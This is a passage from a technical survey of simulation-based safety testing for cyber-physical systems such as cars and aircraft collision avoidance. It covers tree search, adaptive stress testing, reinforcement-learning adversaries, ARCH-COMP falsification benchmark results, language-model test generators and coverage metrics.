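The search depends heavily on how "closest" is defined. Adding metres to metres per second brings back the scale problem. Plain distance also ignores how the system moves. For example, a car 1 metre past the crossing is close to a target at the crossing but will not reverse to get there. Corso and colleagues describe a version by Kim and co-workers that instead estimates the time needed to reach the target and penalises nodes from which earlier attempts failed to add anything new.

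Other versions use the property to guide the tree's growth. Measuring robustness normally requires a complete trace, but a program can calculate upper and lower bounds from an unfinished one. If a car has already reached 90 mph, its final robustness against the 120 mph limit cannot exceed 30. Dreossi and co-workers use such partial robustness to choose which node to extend. Las Vegas tree search, a related method, uses the bounds to abandon a run as soon as a violation is impossible. It also tries long, extreme inputs before short, moderate ones, so it adds detail to the input only when simpler inputs have not produced a violation.

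Koschi and co-workers grew the tree backwards from a collision. This method found rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system more effectively, but it took more computation and required a simulator that could start from any observed state.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need a measure of distance between states. It judges a disturbance by the results of the runs that contained it. ForeSee uses the same method to choose between parts of a formula, but here each branch is a disturbance and each path from the root is the beginning of a run. One iteration has four stages:

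1. **Selection.** Follow the tree from the root, choosing at each step the disturbance with the best average result plus a bonus for rarely tried ones.
2. **Expansion.** On leaving the known tree, add a new node.
3. **Rollout.** Finish the run with random disturbances.
4. **Backpropagation.** Use the result to update the average of every node on the path.

A continuous disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, has infinitely many values. If the search tried a new value on every visit to a node, it would never return to the resulting nodes often enough to evaluate them. Progressive widening therefore limits a node to about k·Nᵅ branches after N visits. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, that is about 25 branches after 100 visits.

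Another solution is to have each branch represent a range of disturbances and use an optimiser to find the best values within it. Zhang and co-workers tried this in 2018 with three optimisers. The tree helped Nelder–Mead considerably, since that method explores little by itself. It helped CMA-ES less because CMA-ES already explores widely.

### The adversary's decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In testing, the agent is an adversary that controls the surroundings. Its task is a Markov decision process, which consists of:

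- **states**, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian;
- **actions**, which are the disturbances the adversary can choose;
- **transitions**, which the simulator computes, including the car's reaction;
- **a reward** after each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The adversary learns a policy, a rule that gives a disturbance for each state. The car's software may also contain a learned policy, but it stays fixed during the search.

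*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early approach that based the reward on robustness. An adversary trained this way looks for the worst violation, no matter how unlikely the disturbances that cause it are.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as follows:

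- at each step before the end, ln p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in the current state;
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus R;
- at the end of a run without a failure, −d, where d is the miss distance.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs the most probable one has the highest total.

Suppose a crossing has two time steps. At each step, the pedestrian walks normally with probability 0.90, speeds up with probability 0.09, or walks normally while the sensor misses them with probability 0.01. R is 100.

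| Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability | Outcome | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0.81 | 5 m gap | −0.2 | −5 | −5.2 |
| speeds up | normal | 0.081 | 2 m gap | −2.5 | −2 | −4.5 |
| speeds up | speeds up | 0.0081 | violation | −4.8 | +100 | 95.2 |
| sensor misses | sensor misses | 0.0001 | violation | −9.2 | +100 | 90.8 |

The run in which the pedestrian speeds up twice scores higher than the double sensor failure, which is 81 times less likely. The miss distance also guides the search from the first row to the second, although neither run fails. The bonus has to be large because with R = 0, the third run would score −4.8 and rank below the near miss at −4.5.

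The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. Once the search has found a violation, it looks only for more likely ones.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. The researchers could not see the system's internal state and controlled the simulation only through random seeds. A given sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the sequence can stand in for the hidden state. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make a small adjustment to a promising disturbance by changing its seed slightly.

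The disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots made when they were not following an instruction. Pilots always obeyed instructions, responding after five seconds to a first instruction and after three to later ones, and the sensors had no noise. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined by the same 500-foot and 100-foot limits as the earlier STL separation rule.

The tree search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters drawn from a model based on US radar data, using 2,000 iterations per search. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not an accident rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then chose the manoeuvres. Importance sampling and dense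 reinforcement learning, which estimate failure rates, have to correct for this kind of bias.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the one told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. Some three-aircraft failures occurred because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and then the same climb rate, so they never separated vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures required sudden, aggressive manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues think these are even less likely than in their model, because the simulation left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots earlier.

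They also used differential adaptive stress testing to search for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. This method runs both systems in parallel with the same seeds and rewards a failure in one and a wide miss in the other. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 such runs, while the reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS failed. The overall comparison favours ACAS X, but the 28 runs show developers what they might lose by switching. In some, TCAS avoided the collision because it warned the pilots earlier, whereas ACAS X alerts late to reduce unnecessary alarms.

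Adaptive stress testing can also find failures other than collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) shows a predicted flight path in which a curved segment continues about 3 nautical miles beyond its intended end.

### The pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 mph. At each step, the adversary chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. They compared Monte Carlo tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The network takes the current state as input and outputs the centre of a bell-shaped distribution from which the program draws the disturbance. After each batch of runs,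 training adjusts the network slightly to favour disturbances that earned more reward.

The table shows how many simulator steps each method used and the reward of the path it found. A reward closer to zero means a more likely failure.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
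| One pedestrian, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The table counts the steps in a single tree search. Koren and colleagues report 100 times as many, because they consider 100 repeated searches necessary for confidence in the result. On that basis, they conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% of the steps, but by their own count the figure is 43% in the second scenario. A single tree search found a collision there in far fewer steps than deep learning. In all three scenarios, the failures that deep learning found were more likely to occur than those tree search found. Much of the difference came from small sensor errors that tree search failed to reduce to zero, but deep learning stayed ahead when Koren and colleagues recalculated the rewards without those errors.

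"More likely" also depends on a substitute for probability. At each step, Koren and colleagues used a reward of −ln(1 + M), where M measures how many standard deviations the disturbance lies from the expected one. One disturbance with M = 10 lowers the total reward by 2.4, while ten with M = 1 lower it by 6.9, so the single extreme disturbance scores higher. Under the bell-shaped distribution they assumed, however, the logarithm of the probability density falls by M²/2, which is 50 for the single disturbance and only 5 in total for the ten smaller ones. The highest-scoring failure may therefore not be the most likely one under their own pedestrian model.

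### Reusable adversaries

A small change to the car's software can make a counterexample useless because it is a fixed list of disturbances, whereas a learned policy can react to the changed car. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) train an adversary once and reuse it on altered versions of the system.

They first tested the idea in a chase on a grid. The adversary had to catch an agent that always moved away from it. They trained the adversary on a 4 × 4 grid against an agent that moved two cells at a time, and it succeeded from 68% of the starting positions. Random adversaries averaged about 10%. The trained adversary then faced changes without further training:

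| Change | Trained adversary | Random adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves 4 cells at a time | 72.5% | 2.9% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 grid | 9.3% | 0.3% |

The adversary worked well against a faster agent and on a slightly larger grid, but it usually failed on the largest grid. Passing a test against an old adversary is therefore weak evidence that a changed system is safe.

Qin and colleagues also prove conditions under which an adversary still works after the system or its starting state changes. An adversary that causes a violation with a margin of τ still causes one in a changed system if that system's behaviour, including every quantity in the formula, always differs from the original's by less than τ. For a new starting state, if the expected total reward differs from the old state's by less than δ, and δ is small enough, the margin is at least τ − δ/γᵀ. Here γ is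 the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and T is the length of the run. With γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, the margin shrinks by at most about 0.27. This theorem assumes that the adversary has learned the best possible policy, which deep learning does not guarantee, but a companion theorem allows for a known error.

Adversaries were trained against two simple car controllers in a driving simulator. In one study, the adversary drove ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control and caused violations in about 55% of runs after roughly two hours of training. In the other, it merged into the tested car's lane. After two and a half hours of training, 71% of runs had ended in a collision, and another seven hours raised this to only 76%.

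### Rewarding each step for its part in the violation

If the reward comes only at the end of a run, it is hard to learn which disturbances helped. Robustness calculated during the run is not much better as a reward, because it depends only on the worst moment so far. Under the 120 mph limit, once a car has reached 119, later throttle settings don't change the robustness unless the speed exceeds 119.

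CRLFal, presented by Gon, Kundu and Ray in 2026, rewards each step according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. For the speed limit, such a reward can depend on the current speed instead of the highest speed so far. Khandait and colleagues describe how CRLFal works. One network, the actor, takes the system's outputs and chooses the next input. The simulator advances, and a monitor calculates the causal contribution from the trace so far. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward of each input, and the actor learns to choose inputs that the critic rates highly.

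In the 2026 competition, CRLFal had a limit of 100 simulations per search, although the rules allowed 1,500. It attempted 16 requirements, ten for the automatic transmission and six for the line of five cars. It broke 15 of them in all ten attempts and the other, the nested five-car requirement, in eight. The average number of simulations in successful attempts ranged from about 4 to 53. Where four or five simulations were enough, the networks had little data to learn from, so random exploration may explain much of the success. The competition results do not separate the effect of random exploration from that of the causal reward.

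In *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications...*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use causal rewards for the opposite purpose, to train controllers that satisfy their requirements. Other recent work applies learned adversaries to harder settings. Chang, Vargas and colleagues test driving systems in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, and *Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robustness Falsification of Partially Observable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers systems whose state is only partly visible. Koren and Kochenderfer had earlier handled hidden states with a network that has memory and receives only the starting conditions and its own previous disturbances.

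### Cost, variety and blame

Learning can require a lot of simulation. In the crossing study, deep learning took at least 800,000 steps. At 100 steps per run, this is 8,000 runs, or more than two days on a simulator that needs 24 seconds per run. Corso and colleagues also warn that training can be complex and brittle. Some algorithms, including CRLFal's, need less simulation because they store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If a trained adversary still works on other versions of the system, testers can reuse it without repeating the full training for each version.

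A trained adversary may also keep causing the same failure. In adaptive stress testing, every failure earns the same bonus, so once the adversary has found a likely failure, it gets no extra reward for finding a second kind. Lee and colleagues found more varied failures by searching from many starting encounters, and in the differential tests they kept the ten best runs from each. Even so, the 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed came from just ten starting encounters. Testers can also add a reward for exploring new disturbances. Tuncali and Fainekos use random trees and add a state only if it differs enough from those already in the tree.

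The most common objection is that the adversary causes crashes no driver could avoid. In two of Koren and colleagues' three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame, so engineers had no reason to change the car. The other scenario, with a single pedestrian starting 4 metres away, exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were on the road. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of responsibility.

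Qin and colleagues instead restrict the adversary's behaviour with temporal-logic rules ranked by priority. The adversary gets a reward for causing a violation only if it obeys all the rules, and the penalty is larger for breaking a higher-priority rule. In the merging study, the adversary had to be far enough ahead of the tested car when it changed lanes, because otherwise it could always cause a crash by driving into the car's side. These rules make the adversary's behaviour more reasonable but don't guarantee that the tested car could have avoided the collision.

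Differential testing gives more direct evidence that a collision was avoidable, because the other system avoided it. The comparison isn't perfect, since the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two simulations diverge. Differential testing also misses any avoidable failure that both systems share.

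## How the search methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the experiments described so far compared a new method with one or two older ones, on requirements that the new method's developers had chosen. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, gives the same requirements to many tools that test or verify systems combining continuous motion with sudden switches. Its falsification category has run since 2017, and its organisers encourage other researchers to compare their methods with its results.

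### Models and rules

The category has seven established models, all of which run quickly compared with a driving simulator.

| Model | What the tester controls | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | throttle and brake | speed stays below 120 mph for 20 seconds |
| Engine fuel controller | throttle and engine speed | air–fuel ratio stays within 0.7% of its target |
| Neural-network magnet controller | target position of a levitating magnet | magnet returns to its target within 2 seconds and stays there for 1 |
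| Chasing cars | throttle and brake of the first of five cars | last two cars stay within 40 units of each other |
| F-16 ground avoidance | initial roll, pitch and yaw | altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds |
| Steam condenser with a neural-network controller | steam flow, from 3.99 to 4.01 | pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35 |
| Pacemaker | lower limit on the heart rate | 8 to 15 paces in 10 seconds |

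Most models have two sets of input rules. With free inputs, each team chooses its own control points and interpolation. With constrained inputs, all teams use signals that can change only at evenly spaced times. The transmission's inputs, for example, can change at most once every five seconds.

Most searches involve chance, so each tool attempts each requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Teams report how many attempts found a violation and how many simulations the successful attempts needed on average. A tool that succeeds only once, by luck, can have a low average, so comparing tools requires both numbers. Running times are hard to compare because teams use their own computers.

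Each team also submits its counterexamples. An organiser reruns them and checks that the inputs are within their ranges, that the trace violates the requirement and that the robustness matches the reported value. Some rejections have harmless causes. ARIsTEO kept the fuel controller's throttle just below 61.2, as the rules require, but the exported file rounded it up to 61.2. Other rejections are more serious, such as those of FalCAuN counterexamples that did not account for what happened between two samples. The organiser does not check the number of simulations each team reports.

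### The 2025 results

In 2025, FReaK, which searches a linear approximation of the system, was tested on 21 requirements with free inputs and found a violation of each one in all ten attempts. It needed fewer simulations than any other tool on 20 of them. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report these results in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* but name no winner, partly because not every tool supports every requirement or type of input.

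Seven requirements were hard for most of the other tools to falsify. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten for five methods, with FReaK's average number of simulations in brackets. ConBO-LS is the Bayesian optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo.

| Requirement, free inputs | Random sampling | ATheNA | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 mph for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 (4.8) |
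| Stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 (8.7) |
| Stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds | 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 (2.4) |
| Magnet returns to target, wider tolerance | not run | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 (30.9) |
| Magnet's movement in the first 3 seconds | not run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (192.3) |
| Five cars, nested spacing rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 (176.7) |
| Steam condenser pressure | not run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (45.1) |

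ATheNA fails to find a violation of the speed limit, although its hand-written score rewards a high throttle and a released brake. Even full throttle only just breaks the limit, at 120.2 mph, so a nearly correct input is not enough.

Many of the other requirements are easy to break. The organisers tried random sampling on 18 requirements with free inputs, and it broke 12 of them in all ten attempts, so breaking those 12 is very weak evidence that a new method is effective. On 11 of the 12, random sampling needed fewer simulations on average than ConBO-LS, although ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it searched for violations of all of a model's requirements at once. ATheNA took 221 simulations on average to break the engine speed limit, compared with 7.6 for random sampling. On the one requirement where FReaK did not lead the other tools, random sampling needed the fewest simulations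 on average.

The input format can matter more than the algorithm. When inputs were free, ConBO-LS used smooth curves and never broke the first-gear requirement. With constrained inputs, it broke the requirement every time, after 10 simulations on average. Random sampling broke it in one attempt out of ten with free inputs and in all ten with constrained inputs. The constrained format allows the throttle to jump, which probably makes the car shift into a gear and straight out again.

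### The 2026 results

CRLFal and GLLMPro joined the competition in 2026, FReaK did not take part, and the results for Ψ-TaLiRo were carried over from 2025. None of the eight tools falsified the steam condenser requirement that FReaK had falsified a year earlier, so when no tool falsifies a requirement in a given year, it may only be because a tool that could do so did not take part.

GLLMPro, by Ali Kaya and Ivan Porres of Åbo Akademi University in Finland, uses a language model to propose tests. According to the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues, its prompt contains the requirement, the system's inputs and outputs, and the robustness of earlier tests. The model, GPT-5 in the competition, returns up to eight test cases at a time. A filter discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, so these do not count towards the 1,500 simulations. Each proposal comes with a short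 reason and a reference to the earlier tests it builds on. Engineers can later use these references to see whether the model was exploring new inputs or refining old ones.

GLLMPro has competition results only for constrained inputs. The table compares it with three other methods on some of the requirements. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, the average number of simulations.

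| Requirement, constrained inputs | Random sampling | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 mph for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) |
| Stay in first gear | 10 (20.5) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (36.4) |
| Stay in fourth gear | 10 (47.9) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (161) |
| If engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472.2) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) |
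| If engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 65 for 20 seconds | 10 (326.8) | 10 (34.6) | 10 (149.4) | 8 (239.1) |
| Pacemaker | 6 (575.8) | not run | 0 | 10 (4.8) |

GLLMPro did best where the names of the signals suggest what to do, such as pressing the throttle to exceed a speed limit. It needed more simulations than random sampling on both gear requirements. CRLFal, which learns its inputs by reinforcement learning, was much faster than the others on the two conditional speed limits.

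### Bounds on how much of the input space fails

A search can miss violations that exist, so the competition encourages teams to report probabilistic guarantees. Only Part-X, another method in Ψ-TaLiRo, has provided them in the last two years. It estimates the share of all possible inputs that violate the requirement, with lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence. This share differs from a failure probability because it treats every input as equally likely.

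The random sampling results allow a rough check of Part-X's bounds on the share of inputs that fail, which Khandait and colleagues do not analyse in depth. If a share p of the inputs fails, random sampling needs 1/p simulations on average to find a failure. For the engine speed limit with free inputs, it needed 7.6, which suggests a share of about 13%. This falls within Part-X's bounds of 9.5% and 18.0%.

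Part-X's estimate and the random sampling result disagree on the speed limit of 50 that applies while the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. With constrained inputs, Part-X puts the failing share at 3.4% or more, so random sampling should need at most about 29 simulations on average to find a failure, but it needed 472. For the nested five-car requirement, Part-X's lower and upper bounds on the failing share are both zero, yet CRLFal found a violation in eight of ten attempts with the same input format. Part-X computes its bounds from Gaussian processes fitted to a limited number of simulations, so the bounds are only as good as that fit. An upper bound of zero is therefore weak evidence that a requirement has no counterexamples.

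### LLM-Falsifier

LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented in September 2026, also has a language model propose the tests, but it gives the model more information about each run. It works as follows:

1. A program reads the names of the inputs from the system's files and the names of the relevant outputs from the formula. It puts them in a prompt with the formula and the range of each input.
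2. The language model proposes one test case.
3. The simulator runs the test, and the monitor computes its robustness and the critical moment, which is the moment that determined the score.
4. If the robustness is negative, the search stops. Otherwise, the program adds the test, its robustness, a few values from the trace and the values at the critical moment to the prompt, and returns to step 2. The prompt keeps the ten most recent tests.

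For the 120 mph limit, the critical moment is when the car is fastest. After the near miss described earlier, the prompt would include a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds. In nested formulas, the program traces the score down to the innermost inequality. The formula G[0,10] F[1,3] (x ≥ 0) requires that, from every moment in the first 10 seconds, x reach zero or more between one and three seconds later. In one example, this is closest to failing from second 2, but the critical moment is second 3, when x is highest in the window from second 3 to second 5. Lowering x slightly at second 3 reduces the robustness from 0.60 to 0.54.

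Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on the 21 requirements that FReaK had attempted with free inputs. They used GPT-5 mini and, to save money, allowed only 100 simulations per attempt. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first against the 2025 tools on 14 requirements. It succeeded in all ten attempts on each of these, so the lower simulation limit does not distort those averages.

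Some of LLM-Falsifier's wins are large. On the requirement that neighbouring cars stay more than 7.5 units apart, it needed 9 simulations on average, while FReaK needed 110.5. Other wins are small enough to be due to chance, such as 4.8 simulations against 5.9 on one of the conditional speed limits. On another five-car requirement, LLM-Falsifier won with an average of 17.1 simulations, but CRLFal, using constrained inputs, needed only 4.5 in the 2026 competition.

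LLM-Falsifier broke six requirements on the first simulation in every attempt. A numerical optimiser has no earlier results to guide its first simulation, but a simple rule of thumb might do nearly as well as LLM-Falsifier. For all six requirements, ATheNA's hand-written scores push inputs towards the ends of their ranges. A tester could therefore hold each input at its minimum or maximum for the whole run. For a car with a throttle and a brake, trying every combination takes only four runs, and one of them breaks the 120 mph limit. The comparison includes random sampling but not this stronger baseline. It also lists random sampling as failing on four requirements where, according to the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues, nobody had run it.

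LLM-Falsifier found no violations of four requirements: the first-gear and fourth-gear rules, the magnet rule with the wider tolerance, and the steam condenser requirement. On the gear rules, the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, which gives the model little to guide its search. The smooth free inputs may also have made these rules harder to break, since GLLMPro and random sampling both broke them every time with constrained inputs. On the magnet rule with the normal tolerance, LLM-Falsifier succeeded once in ten attempts, after 97 simulations. Random sampling succeeded every time, after 39 simulations on average, and would usually have done so within the 100-simulation limit.

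### Which information helps

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt matter by adding them one at a time, using the smaller model GPT-5 nano. The simplest prompt lists the inputs by number, without names or a formula, and gives only the robustness of earlier tests. The table shows the number of successful attempts and the average number of simulations for some of the requirements.

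| Requirement | Numbers only | + names and formula | + values from the trace | + critical moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 mph for 20 seconds | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| If engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| Five cars, nested spacing rule | 0 | 3 (32.0) | 3 (50.0) | 0 |
| Five cars, conditional spacing rule | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |

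For the plain speed limit, names and the formula were enough. The conditional limit also required values from the trace, probably because the model has to balance engine speed against road speed and the robustness reflects only one at a time. Adding the critical moment helped less. On the conditional spacing rule, extra information made the search worse, and the small model with the simplest prompt outperformed GPT-5 mini with the full prompt.

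A stronger model helped most on the harder requirements. When testing the rule that neighbouring cars stay at least 7.5 units apart, GPT-5 mini found a violation in all ten attempts, GPT-5 nano in one, and the open model gpt-oss-20b in none. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

A search method that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. On the transmission benchmark, each step with GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds, presumably almost all spent waiting for the model. LLM-Falsifier needed 4.8 steps on average to violate the conditional limit of 65 mph, or about six and a half minutes. Random sampling needed 185 simulations, which would take about 20 seconds if each run takes a tenth of a second, as Silvetti and colleagues' timings suggest. With a simulator that takes 24 seconds per run, random sampling would take about 74 minutes and LLM-Falsifier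 about eight and a half.

### Familiarity with the benchmarks

The language models may have been trained on these benchmarks. The transmission benchmark has been public since 2015, when Hoxha described it in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*. The competition's repository contains the benchmark models and validation results, and the competition's reports describe ATheNA's hand-written scores, which amount to hints on how to break each requirement.

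Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test whether the models recognised the benchmarks. Their simplest prompt comes closest to such a test because it leaves out the names and the formula, which would make a benchmark harder to recognise. With that prompt, GPT-5 nano needed 25 simulations for the speed limit instead of about one. But even a model that has never seen the benchmark can use the names to work out what a throttle does, so the difference could come from recognising the benchmark or from understanding the names.

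Other evidence suggests that the models did not simply recall the answers. For the speed limit, gpt-oss-20b wrote "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed", which requires no knowledge of the benchmark. For the first-gear rule, ATheNA's published hint gives almost the whole test case, yet LLM-Falsifier never found a violation.

One result fits neither explanation. Every attempt violated the rule for the magnet's first three seconds on the first simulation, even when GPT-5 nano was given only the numbers. In the competition, ConBO-LS, which uses the same toolbox, never violated the rule with the same kind of free inputs, but did so every time with constrained ones. A constant input, which a language model might well try first, may happen to violate the rule, or the two set-ups may differ.

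A better test would use new, unpublished models, or change the limits in the old ones so that the known counterexamples no longer work. Renaming the signals would not be enough, because it would also remove the physical meaning that a language model can legitimately use.

### What the competition cannot show

The benchmarks are much simpler than most autonomous systems. A test of the F-16 model consists of three starting angles, and a test of the transmission consists of ten numbers with the control points that Ψ-TaLiRo uses. None of the models includes a camera or other road users who react to the system under test. A method that works well in ten dimensions may not work in a thousand, and good results on the transmission are weak evidence that a method can find faults in perception.

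Simulation counts also leave out work that teams do beforehand. ATheNA's developers studied the models to write their scores. FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error, looking for the smallest size that still led to a violation. The published averages probably exclude the simulations run in those trials. For FlexiFal's neural-network version, which did not compete in 2025 or 2026, Kundu and colleagues chose the network's structure by checking how often each candidate led to a counterexample on a fixed set of problems, which an engineer with a new system does not have.

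Under the rules, settings should be "reasonable" and not rely on knowledge of the solution, but the organisers use common sense to decide what is reasonable. The results show what each tool can do when its own developers use it, and a first-time user may get worse results.

### Synthetic benchmarks

The organisers added five synthetic models in 2025 because the field had too few benchmarks. The program FalBenchGen trains a neural network to reproduce traces that satisfy a given STL formula, and the network becomes the system under test. Each network takes one or two inputs between 0 and 1, which can change at most once every 6 seconds during a 24-second run, so a test case has at most eight numbers.

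Despite their small size, these models were hard to break. The table shows the number of successful attempts out of ten in 2025.

| Tool | SB1 | SB2 | SB3 | SB4 | SB5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| ATheNA | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| FlexiFal | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| ForeSee | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

FlexiFal's results are not directly comparable with the others. Its averages for SB1, SB4 and SB5 range from 4,000 to 7,000 simulations, far above the competition's limit of 1,500.

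In 2025 and 2026, no tool found an input that violates SB2, which requires that at every moment in the first 18 seconds, the output is either above 90 or falls below 50 within the next 6 seconds. The searches may have been too weak, or the network may have learned the formula so well that no permitted input violates it. A benchmark with a known but hidden counterexample would rule out the second explanation.

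The synthetic models could also help show how much a language model relies on familiarity with the system it is testing. Their outputs have names such as b₁ and b₂ and no physical meaning, so a language model could not rely on knowing what a throttle does. LLM-Falsifier's evaluation did not include these models because it used only free inputs, and the competition defines them only for constrained inputs.

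## Coverage: deciding whether enough has been tested

A search may find no violation because the system is safe or because the search missed one. Coverage helps a tester judge which is more likely, because it measures how much of a space of possibilities the tests have reached. The tester can stop once the tests meet a coverage criterion, such as including every type of junction in every kind of weather.

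Achieving high coverage and finding failures are different goals. After a near miss at the crossing, a search for failures tries many similar test cases because a violation is probably close, but these extra tests barely raise coverage. A tester who wants coverage would use those simulations for situations that no test has reached yet, most of which the car will handle easily. Even a set of tests with full coverage can miss a fault, because a test can reach the kind of situation in which the car fails without using the exact values that cause the failure.

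### Spreading tests over ranges of numbers

Suppose the tester controls one number between 0 and 1, such as the moment when the pedestrian steps out, and can run only four tests. The tester could use the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, or the values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The second set is clearly better spread over the range, and two measures quantify this.

Dispersion is the largest distance from any possible test case to the nearest one that the tester ran:

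dispersion = max over all **x** of (distance from **x** to its nearest test)

With the first set, the value farthest from any test is 1, at a distance of 0.6. With the second set, every value is within 0.125 of a test.

Star discrepancy compares the share of the tests that fall in a region with that region's share of the space:

D\* = max over boxes B of |share of tests in B − share of the space in B|

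Each box has one corner at the origin, so on a line the boxes are intervals that start at 0. The worst interval for the first set runs from 0 to 0.4. It contains all the tests but only 40% of the space, so D\* is 0.6. For the second set, the interval from 0 to 0.125 contains a quarter of the tests and an eighth of the space, so D\* is 0.125. Corso and colleagues subtract D\* from 1 to get a coverage score, which is 0.4 for the first set and 0.875 for the second.

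The restriction to boxes at the origin is necessary. If B could be any region, it could consist of a tiny region around each test. B would then contain every test but almost none of the space, so D\* would be close to 1 for any finite set of tests.

Dispersion and star discrepancy agree on these two sets, but they can differ widely. Suppose the second tester finds a near miss at 0.125 and runs 96 more tests there. Dispersion stays at 0.125, because the added tests don't fill any gaps. Star discrepancy rises to 0.845, which means worse coverage, because 97% of the tests now lie in the first eighth of the space.

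Dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, and one remote corner can determine the result. Corso and colleagues describe an alternative by Esposito and co-workers, which lays a grid over the space and averages the distance from each grid point to its nearest test. It counts no distance as larger than the grid spacing δ:

coverage = 1 − (average of the capped distances) / δ

With grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the two sets of tests score 0.53 and 0.75. With a grid spacing of 0.1, both score 0.36, because the cap then makes a point 0.6 from the nearest test count the same as one 0.1 away. A finer grid describes good coverage in more detail but hides how large the gaps are.

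All of these measures become harder to satisfy as the number of dimensions grows. A test case for the automatic transmission has ten numbers. If each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, trying every combination of 0.25 and 0.75 takes 1,024 tests, about two-thirds of the competition's limit of 1,500. Some untested cases would still be 0.79 away from the nearest tested one.

### States that no test can reach

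The number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run, so testers of long runs sometimes instead measure coverage over states, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. Random trees, which are designed to spread through the state space, were the first safety-testing methods to measure state coverage using dispersion and star discrepancy.

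Many states may be impossible to reach. If a car always brakes in time, no disturbance will put it 2 metres from a pedestrian at 15 metres per second. When only 30% of the state space is reachable, coverage cannot rise much above 0.3, so a tester who waits for 0.95 will never stop. If the system is a black box, the tester doesn't know the reachable share beforehand and cannot correct for it. A collision state that no run has reached may be impossible or untested, and the coverage score is the same in both cases.

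Esposito and co-workers proposed watching how fast coverage grows instead of how high it is:

growth = increase in coverage / number of states added

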